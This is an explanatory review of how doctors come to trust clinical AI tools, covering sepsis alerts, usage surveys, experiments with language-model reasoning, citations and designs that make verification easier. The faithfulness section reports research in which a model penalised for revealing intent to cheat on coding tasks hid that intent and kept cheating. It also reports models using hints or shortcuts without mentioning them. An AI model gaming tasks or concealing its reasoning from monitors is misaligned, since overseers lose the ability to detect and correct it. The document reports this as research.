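Explanations may still help a hospital introduce a system, even if doctors rarely use them to correct its advice. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* reports Australian interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from intensive care about a tool that predicts when a patient will deteriorate. The researchers conclude that explanations matter most for building initial trust, particularly among less experienced staff, and matter less as users become familiar with a tool and see how well it performs. Eleven of the 14 participants mentioned repeated use, consistent performance or accurate predictions as a source of trust.

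The conclusion that explanations become less important as clinicians grow familiar with a tool is a prediction, because none of the participants had used an AI-driven decision tool. Eleven had used simpler systems, and three had used only paper charts. To test the prediction, researchers would have to follow clinicians from their first day with a tool.

The participants also saw cases in which two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same alert. In one case, the first method gave the most weight to the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, while the second didn't list it among its three main factors. Such disagreements didn't worry participants much as long as the alert was accurate. A nurse said an alert was worth taking seriously even if its explanation was "not that great", because staff would examine the patient anyway.

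That is a reasonable attitude to an alert that prompts someone to check on a patient, but it would be riskier with a recommendation to give a drug. One senior doctor would trust such a tool to list the patients to see first, but not to choose drugs or doses. The researchers also used only cases in which the prediction was correct. In practice, clinicians don't know whether an alert is correct, and they might have taken the conflicting explanations more seriously if some of the alerts had been false.

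Clinicians at a Danish online mental health clinic set similar limits. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, watched psychologists try a model that suggests which of four treatments suits a new patient. The psychologists first tried to make sense of the output, then considered the risks, and finally decided under what conditions they would rely on it. They accepted the model for screening patients before an interview, provided the clinic had safeguards such as flagging suicide risk. They valued explanations that resembled their own reasoning and displays of the model's uncertainty, but they also wanted continuing evidence of how well the model performed.

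Clinicians often rank testing above explanation as a reason to trust a system. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six health professionals and collected 41 questionnaires. Participants ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in trust, though they still wanted explanations. Some of the intensive care clinicians who talked through the sepsis cases said they would read the evidence and decide whether to trust the tool before using it. One wanted to see a study in a leading medical journal showing that the tool improved outcomes.

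This creates what Sivaraman and colleagues, citing earlier research, call a chicken-and-egg problem. Clinicians won't follow a system without a convincing trial, but a trial can't show much benefit if the clinicians in it ignore the system.

Familiarity with AI seems to matter too. In a Spanish online survey from late 2024, 165 health professionals and students read scenarios in which AI helped with diagnosis, prognosis or treatment, and rated how much they trusted it. Participants more familiar with AI trusted it more, but most reported only low to moderate familiarity. Physicians and younger participants were more accepting of AI.

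Respondents rated systems that were described to them, and the survey didn't include observations of anyone using one. It also can't show whether familiarity with AI leads people to trust it or whether people who already trust it are more likely to become familiar with it.

Few clinicians can test a system themselves, so much of their trust depends on other people's work. In their reanalysis of the Dutch interviews, Mingels and Penders found that clinicians largely delegate trust and accountability to institutions. A doctor may assume that regulators, the hospital and its technical staff have checked a system, much as doctors do with a blood test or a scanner. This saves each doctor from repeating the checks, but it works only if someone has done them. The clinicians also reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors when using AI. Some learned how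 the systems behaved by experimenting with them, which gave them practical knowledge that a technical description might not have provided.

### How two hospital systems introduced sepsis alerts

Clinicians came to accept two early warning systems for sepsis after some initial ambivalence, according to Sivaraman and colleagues. Duke University's hospital introduced Sepsis Watch in 2018, and Johns Hopkins used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) in five hospitals. Both institutions developed their own tools, unlike the many hospitals that use Epic's ready-made score.

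Sepsis Watch uses a deep neural network, which clinicians can't read. Its developers wrote in 2020 that they had concentrated on defining the problem with front-line staff, respecting clinicians' discretion and collecting regular feedback. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team watched the scores, reviewed the records of high-risk patients and phoned the emergency doctors. So doctors usually heard about a score from a nurse who had already looked at the case and could answer questions about it.

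Sivaraman and colleagues suggest three reasons why clinicians accepted these systems. First, the developers could test predictions of sepsis against what happened to patients, which is much harder to do for treatment advice. Second, the alerts helped staff coordinate care and decide whom to see first, without replacing their judgement. Third, clinicians who distrusted the alerts could easily ignore them. This last reason makes acceptance a weak measure of success, since staff may not object to a system they never use.

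Johns Hopkins researchers reported in 2022 that clinicians evaluated 89 percent of TREWS alerts and confirmed suspected sepsis in 38 percent of those they evaluated, or about 34 percent of all alerts. Clinicians were not accepting every alert, but these figures don't show whether they dismissed the right ones.

When clinicians confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours, patients with sepsis received antibiotics sooner. Their in-hospital death rate, adjusted for how ill they were, was also 3.3 percentage points lower than when clinicians confirmed the alert later or not at all. The hospitals didn't assign patients to these groups at random, so clinicians may have responded faster when symptoms were more obvious or the ward was quieter, and either could affect survival in ways the adjustment missed. In their survey of earlier research, Sivaraman and colleagues say that sepsis warning systems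 have generally not changed treatment or outcomes, so the TREWS results may depend on how these hospitals used the alerts.

### How many doctors use AI in 2026

Many physicians now use AI, mostly for other tasks. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* polled 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Its summary states that over 80 percent currently use AI at work, but the detailed results give 81 percent for "awareness or use", including 9 percent who were uncertain which AI tools their practice offered. The share who reported at least one use was 72 percent, up from 48 percent in 2024 and 38 percent in 2023.

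| Use in practice | 2024 (percent) | 2026 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13 | 39 |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20 | 30 |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21 | 28 |
| Summaries of patients' charts | 12 | 28 |
| Help with diagnosis | 12 | 17 |

Most experiments on explanations study diagnosis, but doctors' use of AI for diagnosis has grown much more slowly than their use of it for summaries. A doctor can check a draft visit note against their memory of the visit, but to check a summary of research properly, they have to read the research.

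The physicians' stated conditions for wider adoption resemble those in the interviews. Validation of safety and effectiveness was important to 88 percent, and assurances about data privacy to 86 percent. In addition, 85 percent said they should be consulted about or responsible for adopting AI in their practice. Most (88 percent) were at least mildly concerned about losing skills, and that loss would also make it harder for them to check AI in future.

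Later surveys suggest that doctors now use AI routinely. *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains* (Hughes, 2026) reports that more than 65 percent of physicians use AI daily or weekly for clinical or administrative work, according to Doximity, a company that sells AI tools to doctors. In November, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) described another survey in which many physicians used AI to review medical literature and make clinical decisions, despite concerns about its accuracy.

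Usage records avoid the problem that people may misreport what they do. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* summarises an October 2026 study of 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers medical questions. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Over that period, the clinicians sent 270 million queries, an average of about 280 each. About 52 percent of the queries concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment, and about 14 percent concerned diagnosis.

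These records show what clinicians asked, but not whether they followed the answers or how their patients fared. Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, said that physicians often use the service in areas where they lack specific expertise. They most need help in those areas but are also least able to judge an answer by its content.

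## Can doctors check the reasoning of a language model?

A doctor who asks a language model about an unfamiliar problem can often read its reasons and sources along with its answer. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* describes a case where this could prevent a mistake. A 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma has had a racing heartbeat for an hour. Without outside tools, OpenAI's o3 model recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. With tools, it initially chose adenosine again, then searched the guidelines, found that the drug can dangerously narrow the airways of people with asthma, and recommended verapamil instead.

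A doctor can check this argument by looking for the asthma in the patient's record and the warning in the guideline. If both are there, the argument is sound, even if something else made the model choose verapamil. Doctors can therefore check whether a language model's reasons are medically sound without knowing whether those reasons led to its answer. How much they can learn depends on what the model shows them.

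| What the doctor sees | What a check can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Whether the stated facts match the record and support the conclusion | Whether the model left out contrary evidence, and whether this reasoning produced the answer |
| List of alternative diagnoses | Whether the list includes a condition the doctor has in mind | Whether the right diagnosis is one that neither the doctor nor the model thought of |
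| Cited sources | Whether a source exists and supports the statement | Whether the statement applies to this patient, and whether other sources disagree |
| Single claims matched to guidelines | Whether each claim agrees with the guideline | Whether the claims together justify the recommendation |

### Written reasoning and radiologists' diagnoses

Spitzer and colleagues randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups and gave them all the same 20 cases, each with a short description and a CT or MRI scan. One group had no AI, and the other three each saw output from OpenAI's GPT-4 in a different format. The plain answer named a diagnosis with little or no justification. The differential diagnosis listed five conditions, the most likely first, with a short reason for each. The written reasoning led step by step to a single diagnosis.

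| Advice | Radiologists | Model right (percent of cases) | Change in radiologists' accuracy, in points (95 percent confidence interval) | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | | | |
| Plain answer | 24 | 75 | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25 to 31 |
| Differential diagnosis | 30 | 65 | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63 to 80 |
| Written reasoning | 23 | 80 | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30 |

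In the table, a differential diagnosis counts as right only if the correct condition came first. The correct condition was somewhere on the list in 80 percent of cases. Where the last column gives a range, the lower figure is for wrong diagnoses with a medically correct explanation.

Radiologists who saw the model's written reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a plain answer (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support this, at least when reasoning is compared with a plain answer, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with either format.

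Part of the improvement may have come from the model being right more often, since GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 15 when it gave a plain answer. That extra correct case could add up to 5 percentage points to the radiologists' accuracy if they all followed it. The radiologists also followed right diagnoses more readily with written reasoning, even when the reasoning was faulty. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation wrong, 94 percent followed the diagnosis with written reasoning and 81 percent with a plain answer. Following a right diagnosis is good for the patient, but a radiologist who was checking the reasoning should have been more hesitant when it was faulty.

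Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the model's accuracy in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, written reasoning kept its advantage. They then looked only at cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Doctors' accuracy in those cases was 77.6 percent without AI, 89.6 percent with a plain answer, 95.8 percent with a differential diagnosis and 94.0 percent with written reasoning, and the reasoning had no significant effect. These percentages are consistent with only eight such cases, and the restriction excludes cases where the advice could have made the most difference.

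The high rate at which radiologists followed wrong diagnoses when shown a differential diagnosis is harder to interpret. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five conditions looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of others. But the model put a wrong diagnosis first in seven cases with this format, compared with four for written reasoning, and radiologists might have made the same mistakes in the additional cases without the model. Each radiologist answered each case only once, so there is no earlier, unaided answer to compare with.

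The model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. On these cases, a radiologist who copied all of the model's answers would have done better than one who tried to check them.

A smaller experiment also found little sign that the format of an explanation helps physicians judge it. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose lung diseases with a conversational AI that presented its explanations as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The format affected how long the physicians took, how demanding they found the task and how much they trusted the AI, but had no significant effect on their accuracy. They trusted and liked highlighted text most. Their accuracy averaged at least 95 percent whether the AI made few mistakes or more, so a better format could not have raised it much.

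### Physicians who changed their minds

Physicians are willing to revise a decision after a language model disagrees with them. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor describing chest discomfort after a walk. The physicians answered four questions about the case and could change each answer after getting advice from GPT-4. Their average score rose from 47 to 65 percent when the actor was a white man and from 63 to 80 percent when the actor was a Black woman.

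Goh and colleagues randomised which actor each physician saw, to test for racial and gender bias. All the physicians got advice from the AI, so the study could measure improvement only by comparing their answers before and after the advice. Some of that improvement may come from having a second chance to think.

Much of the improvement came from the first question, about what to do with the patient. Only 12 percent of the physicians initially chose the right answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Most of the others would have arranged an urgent stress test within a few days. GPT-4's prepared advice on this question was right, so the experiment shows that physicians can accept good advice but gives little evidence about whether they would have rejected bad advice. When Goh and colleagues put the case to ChatGPT again in May 2024,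 it sometimes recommended the stress test, which would have given physicians who had initially chosen that test an argument for keeping the wrong answer.

The physicians could chat with the model for the last two questions. The transcripts show that many pasted in the whole question, some asked about guidelines or clinical trials, and others tested a belief of their own, such as that a particular drug was unsafe for this patient. One asked, "Why is sacubitril/valsartan not the right answer?" Follow-up questions like this can expose a weak argument, but the same model may repeat its mistake in the reply. In a survey afterwards, physicians asked for citations, which would let them check an answer against sources the model didn't write.

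Deliberately wrong AI advice makes physicians' diagnostic reasoning worse. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, summarises a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group had access to error-free suggestions, while the other had access to suggestions in which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, although only about 70 percent of participants consulted the AI. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which didn't prevent the harm. The course may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

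### Choosing between two accounts of the same case

The three physicians in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* compared o3's step-by-step reasoning with and without tools on 315 cases that included images. They preferred the version with tools in 84 percent of cases. The researchers sorted the reasons by what the model had done to earn this preference:

- In 119 of the 265 cases, it cited literature or guidelines.
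- In 69, it pointed to the relevant part of an image.
- In 66, it corrected itself along the way.
- In 11, it used a clinical calculator.

In the other 50 cases, the most common complaint was that the reasoning was circular (21 cases). In 15, the model had found relevant evidence but misapplied it. A physician needs medical knowledge to notice misapplied evidence, so these rejections are a sign that experts can judge the content of the reasoning.

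The physicians also ranked the final answers from both versions and the older GPT-4o by how willing they would be to adopt them. The researchers counted ranking a wrong answer first as over-reliance and ranking a right answer second or third as aversion.

| | Wrong answers ranked first (over-reliance) | Right answers ranked lower (aversion) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with tools | 23.9% | 4.6% |
| o3 without tools | 27.4% | 52.9% |

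The ranking method could have produced much of the gap in aversion, so the gap may overstate the benefit of visible tool use. Physicians could rank only one answer first. When both versions of o3 were right about a case, they had to place one lower, and the researchers counted that as aversion. The version with tools came first in nearly all the cases it got right, so the other version would usually have been ranked lower when both were right.

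The over-reliance figures have the opposite problem. If all three answers were wrong, the physician still had to rank one first, even if they wouldn't have acted on any of them. This probably happened often, since o3 with tools was right in only 34.9 percent of cases.

Still, the physicians ranked the tool-using version first in about 95 percent of the cases it got right and only 24 percent of those it got wrong, so they could usually tell good answers from bad. But they may have recognised the right answer rather than followed the reasoning. Many of the cases came from examinations and textbooks, and nobody recorded what the physicians would have answered on their own. There were only three physicians, so the result may also depend on who they were.

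As language models improve, physicians may find it harder to tell them apart by reading what they write. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, 37 physicians rated case analyses by several language models. Models with higher scores on medical benchmarks received higher ratings, but the gains in ratings shrank as scores rose. The benchmarks may detect differences among the best models that physicians miss or that matter little to them.

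Surface features such as the length of the reasoning can also help. *Medical reasoning in LLMs* analysed DeepSeek R1, a model that displays its reasoning, and found that longer reasoning was more often wrong. The paper suggests showing doctors the length as a warning sign. This rule of thumb has some evidence behind it, but it can't locate the error and would miss a confident mistake in a short text. A hospital would also have to retest the pattern with each new model.

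### Is the written reasoning faithful?

A language model's written reasoning may not describe how the model reached its answer. One way to check is to remove steps from the reasoning, because removing a step that contributed to the answer should sometimes change that answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), researchers asked commercial language models to answer medical exam questions with step-by-step reasoning. They then replaced one step at a time with a redaction mark and ran the model again.

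They also recorded the direction of the changes:

net effect = damage rate − rescue rate

The damage rate is how often removing a reasoning step makes a right answer wrong, and the rescue rate is how often it makes a wrong answer right. If the damage rate is 12 percent and the rescue rate is 2 percent, the net effect is 12 minus 2, or 10 percentage points, and the steps were mostly useful. A net effect near zero means that removing steps is as likely to help as to harm. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found that only about ten percent of the steps individually affected the answer, and that removing them improved answers about as often as it damaged them.

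*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports an even lower figure for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6-R. Across 486 medical questions, removing any single step of its reasoning changed the model's answer less than 2 percent of the time. The paper describes such reasoning as decorative.

That conclusion may be too strong. Suppose the reasoning lists fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray as three signs of pneumonia. Someone who crosses out the cough will still diagnose pneumonia, because the other two signs remain. The model can also work out a missing step from the question, which still contains all the facts. So when removing a single step leaves the answer unchanged, we can't tell whether the model didn't use its reasoning or the reasoning was partly redundant.

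Planted hints give clearer evidence because researchers know what changed the answer. They add a hint that points to a wrong option, see whether the model switches to that option, and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, earlier research found that language models sometimes use a hint without mentioning it, or follow a biased pattern while writing reasoning that seems independent of it.

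Clinical records contain many things that could act as hints. For example, a referral letter for a patient with chest pain may include the phrase "probably reflux". If this phrase influences the model to diagnose reflux, its explanation may discuss meals and posture without mentioning the letter. That explanation might persuade a doctor who would have been suspicious of a diagnosis copied from the referral.

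*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) describes 17 ways of editing a model's reasoning and 13 ways of editing the medical question, some of which change the clinical facts. In one example, the researchers rewrote the question, but the model's reasoning still addressed the original. A doctor could catch this fault by comparing the reasoning with the patient's record, because the two would contradict each other. The same comparison would not reveal an unmentioned hint, which creates no contradiction.

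Training can make such omissions more common. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalised a model for written reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) also reports that models can take shortcuts without mentioning them.

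*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* argues that evaluators should score faithfulness separately from correctness and completeness, because reasoning can be correct and complete without having caused the answer. The paper found no clinical research that compares a model's written reasoning with its internal calculations. Researchers have made that comparison only with general models outside medicine.

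An argument can be sound even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. If the record confirms the asthma and the guideline contains the warning, verapamil is the better choice however the model arrived at it. Faithfulness matters more when the doctor wants to judge the model, because a good argument about one patient is a reason to trust the model with others only if the model reaches its answers by such arguments. Faithfulness also matters when the doctor can't check every relevant fact, because a model that starts from an answer can present only the evidence that supports it.

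### Does written reasoning encourage deference?

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) concludes that people should be actively discouraged from asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. It argues that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a model seem to think, and that people let something make judgements for them only if they believe it can judge.

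In Lack and colleagues' account, people defer to a model when they regard it as a thinker and also believe that it knows more than they do. They don't claim that the first belief is enough by itself. Everyone regards other humans as thinkers, but few would ask a random stranger to calculate a drug dose. People who hold both beliefs may accept the model's conclusion instead of assessing the evidence themselves, as a patient may accept a specialist's opinion without weighing the test results.

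People learn how far to trust a machine by seeing how often it is right. Someone whose washing machine keeps underestimating the time left will soon stop believing the display. To judge a chatbot this way, a doctor has to find out later which of its answers were right, and fluent reasoning may make that check seem unnecessary. Doctors may also trust a model on other tasks because it performed well on one narrow task.

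The text users read may also reflect the model's calculation less closely than they think. Lack and colleagues point out that many products hide the full reasoning and show only a summary by a smaller model or a label such as "analysing". *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* used o3 partly because newer models hid the steps and tool use that the physicians were supposed to assess.

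This is a conceptual argument, and the radiology experiment gives it only mixed support. Radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning followed correct diagnoses even when the explanations were faulty, as Lack and colleagues would expect. But they didn't follow wrong diagnoses noticeably more often than radiologists who saw only the answer. Deference can also be reasonable when the model is more accurate than the doctor, as GPT-4 was in that experiment. And a ban on reasons would have a drawback, since the doctor in the asthma example would see the name of a drug without the warning that justified it. The argument is more convincing as a case against treating written reasoning as proof that the model understood the patient.

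### Do the cited sources support the answer?

Citations let a doctor check an answer without relying on the model's description of itself. In *Clinical Reasoning AI for Oncology Treatment Planning* (2026), clinicians who tried the OncoBrain assistant praised its links to guidelines, and several compared OncoBrain with OpenEvidence, a question-answering service. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) presents UroBot, a urology chatbot that puts references in the text and shows a preview of each source, so a doctor can check a passage without opening the whole document.

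A citation protects the patient only if someone reads the source. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1 percent of people who see a Google AI summary click a link to check it. Doctors making treatment decisions may well be more careful than people searching the web, but a doctor who wants a quick answer between patients has a similar reason not to click.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when physicians do read the sources. Their system, CORA, runs up to three searches of a library of dermatology guidelines and textbook passages, stopping once it rates what it has found as enough to answer the question. A language model then answers from the ten best passages and lists those it used.

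Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers and sources, judged whether each source contained enough information to support the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The advice led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones.

For 80.2 percent of questions, a majority of the physicians found at least one source that supported the answer, but they judged only 60.6 percent of the individual sources supportive. So a reader who opens a single citation from a system like this has a considerable chance of picking one that doesn't support the answer, even if another does.

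A supportive source was a useful sign that the answer was right. CORA was right on 92.9 percent of questions with at least one supportive source and 65.8 percent of those without. Applied to the 192 questions that three physicians rated, these percentages imply about 24 wrong answers, about 11 of them with a supportive source. A doctor who accepted every supported answer and questioned all the others would have caught about 13 of the 24 wrong answers, but would also have questioned about 25 right ones.

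What physicians did after reading the sources depended strongly on whether they judged any of them supportive.

| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right: physician switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right at first, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

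Physicians who had the right answer almost always kept it against wrong advice when the sources seemed unsupportive, but usually gave it up when a source seemed supportive, keeping it only 34.8 percent of the time. This measure includes only cases where relying on the advice could make a difference, so it doesn't count physicians as deferential when they simply lacked knowledge. But the 34.8 percent is based on just 23 decisions, and its confidence interval runs from 17.2 to 52.6 percent.

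The table also can't show that the citations persuaded anyone. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have rated the sources more generously. Chanda and colleagues didn't test the answers without citations, and they acknowledge that only an experiment that varies the sources independently of the answers could show whether the citations were persuasive. They cite earlier research in which even randomly chosen citations increased trust in a model's answers, but that research relied on non-experts' reports of their own trust.

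A source can seem to support a wrong answer because it covers the right subject but doesn't answer the question. A textbook passage may list a drug as a treatment for a skin disease, when the question is what to give a pregnant patient with that disease. Chanda and colleagues say that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers. That seems too strong for questions that ask for the single best option, because a source can correctly support the second-best one. A doctor who reads such a source correctly will find nothing wrong with the citation and still choose the wrong treatment.

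The experiment made checking easier than it is in practice. The software highlighted the relevant sentences, no question had more than five sources, and the physicians had to rate every source before they could continue. The questions also came only from the 45.5 percent of the full set for which CORA classified the evidence it had found as sufficient. Doctors may need help most with the others. But the physicians couldn't see which guideline or textbook a passage came from, and knowing that might have helped them decide how much weight to give it.

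Better models may give fewer wrong answers, but the remaining ones won't necessarily be easier to catch. CORA used Llama 4 Scout, a model with public weights that a clinic could run on its own computers. When Chanda and colleagues tested the stronger GPT-5 on the benchmark questions, it was right 92.7 percent of the time without the library and 93.0 percent with it. For a model like this, citations on such questions are useful mainly because a doctor can check them, so their value depends on how well the doctor does so.

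### Checking one claim at a time

A long answer may contain a dozen claims, and a citation at the end of a paragraph doesn't show which of them it supports. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for checking each claim separately. A language model answers a medical question. Software then splits the answer into single claims, compares each one with passages retrieved from guidelines, and rewrites any claim it classifies as false. The doctor can see which passage goes with each claim.

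Comparing one sentence with one passage takes a doctor little time and doesn't require judging the whole treatment plan. It can expose an invented dose or an outdated recommendation that would be easy to miss in fluent text. However, a language model also makes these comparisons, so the mark of approval beside a claim may be wrong.

Checking claims separately can also miss what the answer leaves out. When o3 recommended adenosine for the woman with asthma, it said that she had a certain type of heart rhythm and that adenosine was the standard first treatment for it. Both claims could pass a check against a guideline's general recommendation. The danger came from her asthma, which the answer didn't mention, and no claim in the answer would have led the software to look for it.

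In a 2026 oncology trial with 356 clinicians, claim-by-claim checking raised trust from 27 to 67 percent. This was a large effect (d = 0.94, or almost one standard deviation). If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average clinician with claim-by-claim checking trusted the advice more than about 83 percent of clinicians without it.

These figures measure trust and don't show whether clinicians made better decisions. To find out, researchers would have to show clinicians some wrong recommendations, including ones that contain only true claims, and record what the clinicians decide.

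## Which designs make a doctor's checking work better?

A doctor can often compare one claim with one guideline passage in less than a minute, which is much quicker than working out the treatment alone. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it makes the AI's answer easier to verify than to work out from scratch. Some designs try to make checking easier, and others try to get people to check more. Much of the evidence for these designs comes from lay people, and the tests with clinicians are small.

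### The cost of verifying an answer

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If an AI's answer is only that the maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check it. If the AI also draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

A numerical example shows how much the cost of checking matters. Suppose a doctor needs 10 minutes to reach a diagnosis alone, and the AI is right in 80 percent of cases. If a check takes 1 minute and always exposes a wrong answer, the doctor spends 1 minute on every case and another 10 on the 20 percent that fail, an average of 3 minutes. If a check takes 9 minutes, the average is 11, and the doctor would save time by ignoring the AI. Checking saves time only if

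c < a × s

where c is the time a check takes, a is the share of the AI's answers that are right, and s is the time the doctor needs alone. Accuracy can improve too. If the doctor gets 70 percent of the failed cases right, 94 percent of all cases end correctly. Fok and Weld use the term complementary performance for a result that is better than either the person or the AI achieves alone.

Fok and Weld classified 29 comparisons from earlier research by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. All five comparisons with verifiable explanations produced complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 produced it, and in those three, people also achieved it with just the AI's predictions and confidence scores. But Fok and Weld made the classification after the results were published, and the five successes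 came from mazes, trivia and other written questions. The only comparison about treating patients, the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, did not produce complementary performance.

Controlled experiments support the principle for lay people. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes experiments with participants recruited online. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), the 2022 paper's five studies included 731 people, and explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task.

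### An easy check and a hard one

An AI's warning about a drug interaction is easy to check when it cites a source. Suppose a patient takes ten drugs, and an AI warns that two of them, simvastatin and clarithromycin, can damage muscle when taken together, and links to the drug label. The doctor confirms that both drugs are on the patient's list and reads one sentence of the label. Finding the interaction without the AI could mean checking all 45 pairs of drugs.

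But this check works only when the AI reports an interaction. If it says that none of the ten drugs interact, no single citation can prove it, and the doctor still has 45 pairs to check. Fok and Weld describe a similar limit in the maze, where a drawn route that crosses a wall doesn't prove there is no other way out.

A heat map of a diffuse lung finding is hard to check. Suppose an X-ray shows a faint haze across both lungs, the AI diagnoses pneumonia, and the heat map colours most of both lungs. Fluid from heart failure can cause a similar haze, and the map might look much the same for either diagnosis. To decide between them, the doctor has to read the whole image and consider the patient's temperature, blood tests and heart history, which is the same work as diagnosing without AI. A map that highlighted something outside the lungs would be a warning, but the AI might still be right, and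 the doctor would still have to find the diagnosis. A heat map could be much more useful for a small nodule, because the doctor would have only one spot to examine.

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tried to make AI chest X-ray diagnoses easier to verify. Their display shows four X-rays in which physicians have confirmed the disease the AI suggests, so the doctor can compare them with the patient's X-ray. They tested it on 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each physician judged 12 images, three with each of four displays.

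| | Accuracy when the AI was right (percent) | Accuracy when the AI was wrong (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45 | 24 |
| AI diagnosis only | 64 | 27 |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65 | 25 |
| Diagnosis and four reference images | 69 | 27 |

Each figure has a margin of error of at least 12 points, so the reference images had no clear advantage over the diagnosis alone. With reference images, accuracy was 70 percent when the AI was right and about 55 percent across all cases, compared with 52 percent across all cases for the diagnosis alone. Solomon and colleagues mistakenly describe the 70 percent as overall accuracy. They also infer that physicians fell back on their own expertise when the AI was wrong, but physicians without AI got only 24 percent of those cases right, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could have changed.

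All four reference images showed the disease the AI had suggested, so they could remind a physician what that disease looks like, but not how it differs from the alternatives.

### Evidence for and against several diagnoses

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a design called evaluative AI. The system presents evidence for and against several diagnoses, so the doctor compares them instead of deciding whether to accept one that the system recommends and defends. For the patient with hazy lungs, it might list fever as evidence for pneumonia, and an enlarged heart and swollen legs as evidence for heart failure.

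Fok and Weld's principle suggests why this might work. They imagine a maze with three exits, where an AI says which exit is closest. Drawing the route to that exit would do little to help someone check the answer, because another exit might be closer. They expect drawing the shortest route to each exit would help. Diagnosis is often similar, since a doctor wants to know which disease is most likely, and evidence for one disease isn't enough to show that.

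The clinical evidence is limited. In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, the two positive results on safety came from displays designed to make clinicians weigh alternatives. But a list of alternatives may not be enough. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's five possible diagnoses often followed the top one when it was wrong, though the list didn't give the evidence against each diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) describes research on how explanations affect clinicians' biases as rudimentary, and reports that explanations have reduced some biases and worsened others.

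Evaluative AI also takes more of the doctor's time. With four possible diagnoses, the doctor has to read the evidence for and against each, which makes eight sets of evidence instead of one. Fok and Weld warn that such designs can increase mental effort and slow decisions down. The doctor also depends on the system to include the right diagnosis and to report the evidence fairly.

### The doctor's own judgement first

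If doctors record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, the AI's answer can't influence how they examine the patient or the image. Recording it first also makes disagreement obvious, and the dermatologists in the eye-tracking experiment looked more closely when they disagreed with the AI. Xu and colleagues found signs that physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first, though the groups were very small.

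The first reading takes as long as an unaided diagnosis, so this design suits an AI that gives a second opinion better than one that a hospital buys to save time. The design also gives the hospital a record of how often doctors abandon right answers and how often they correct wrong ones.

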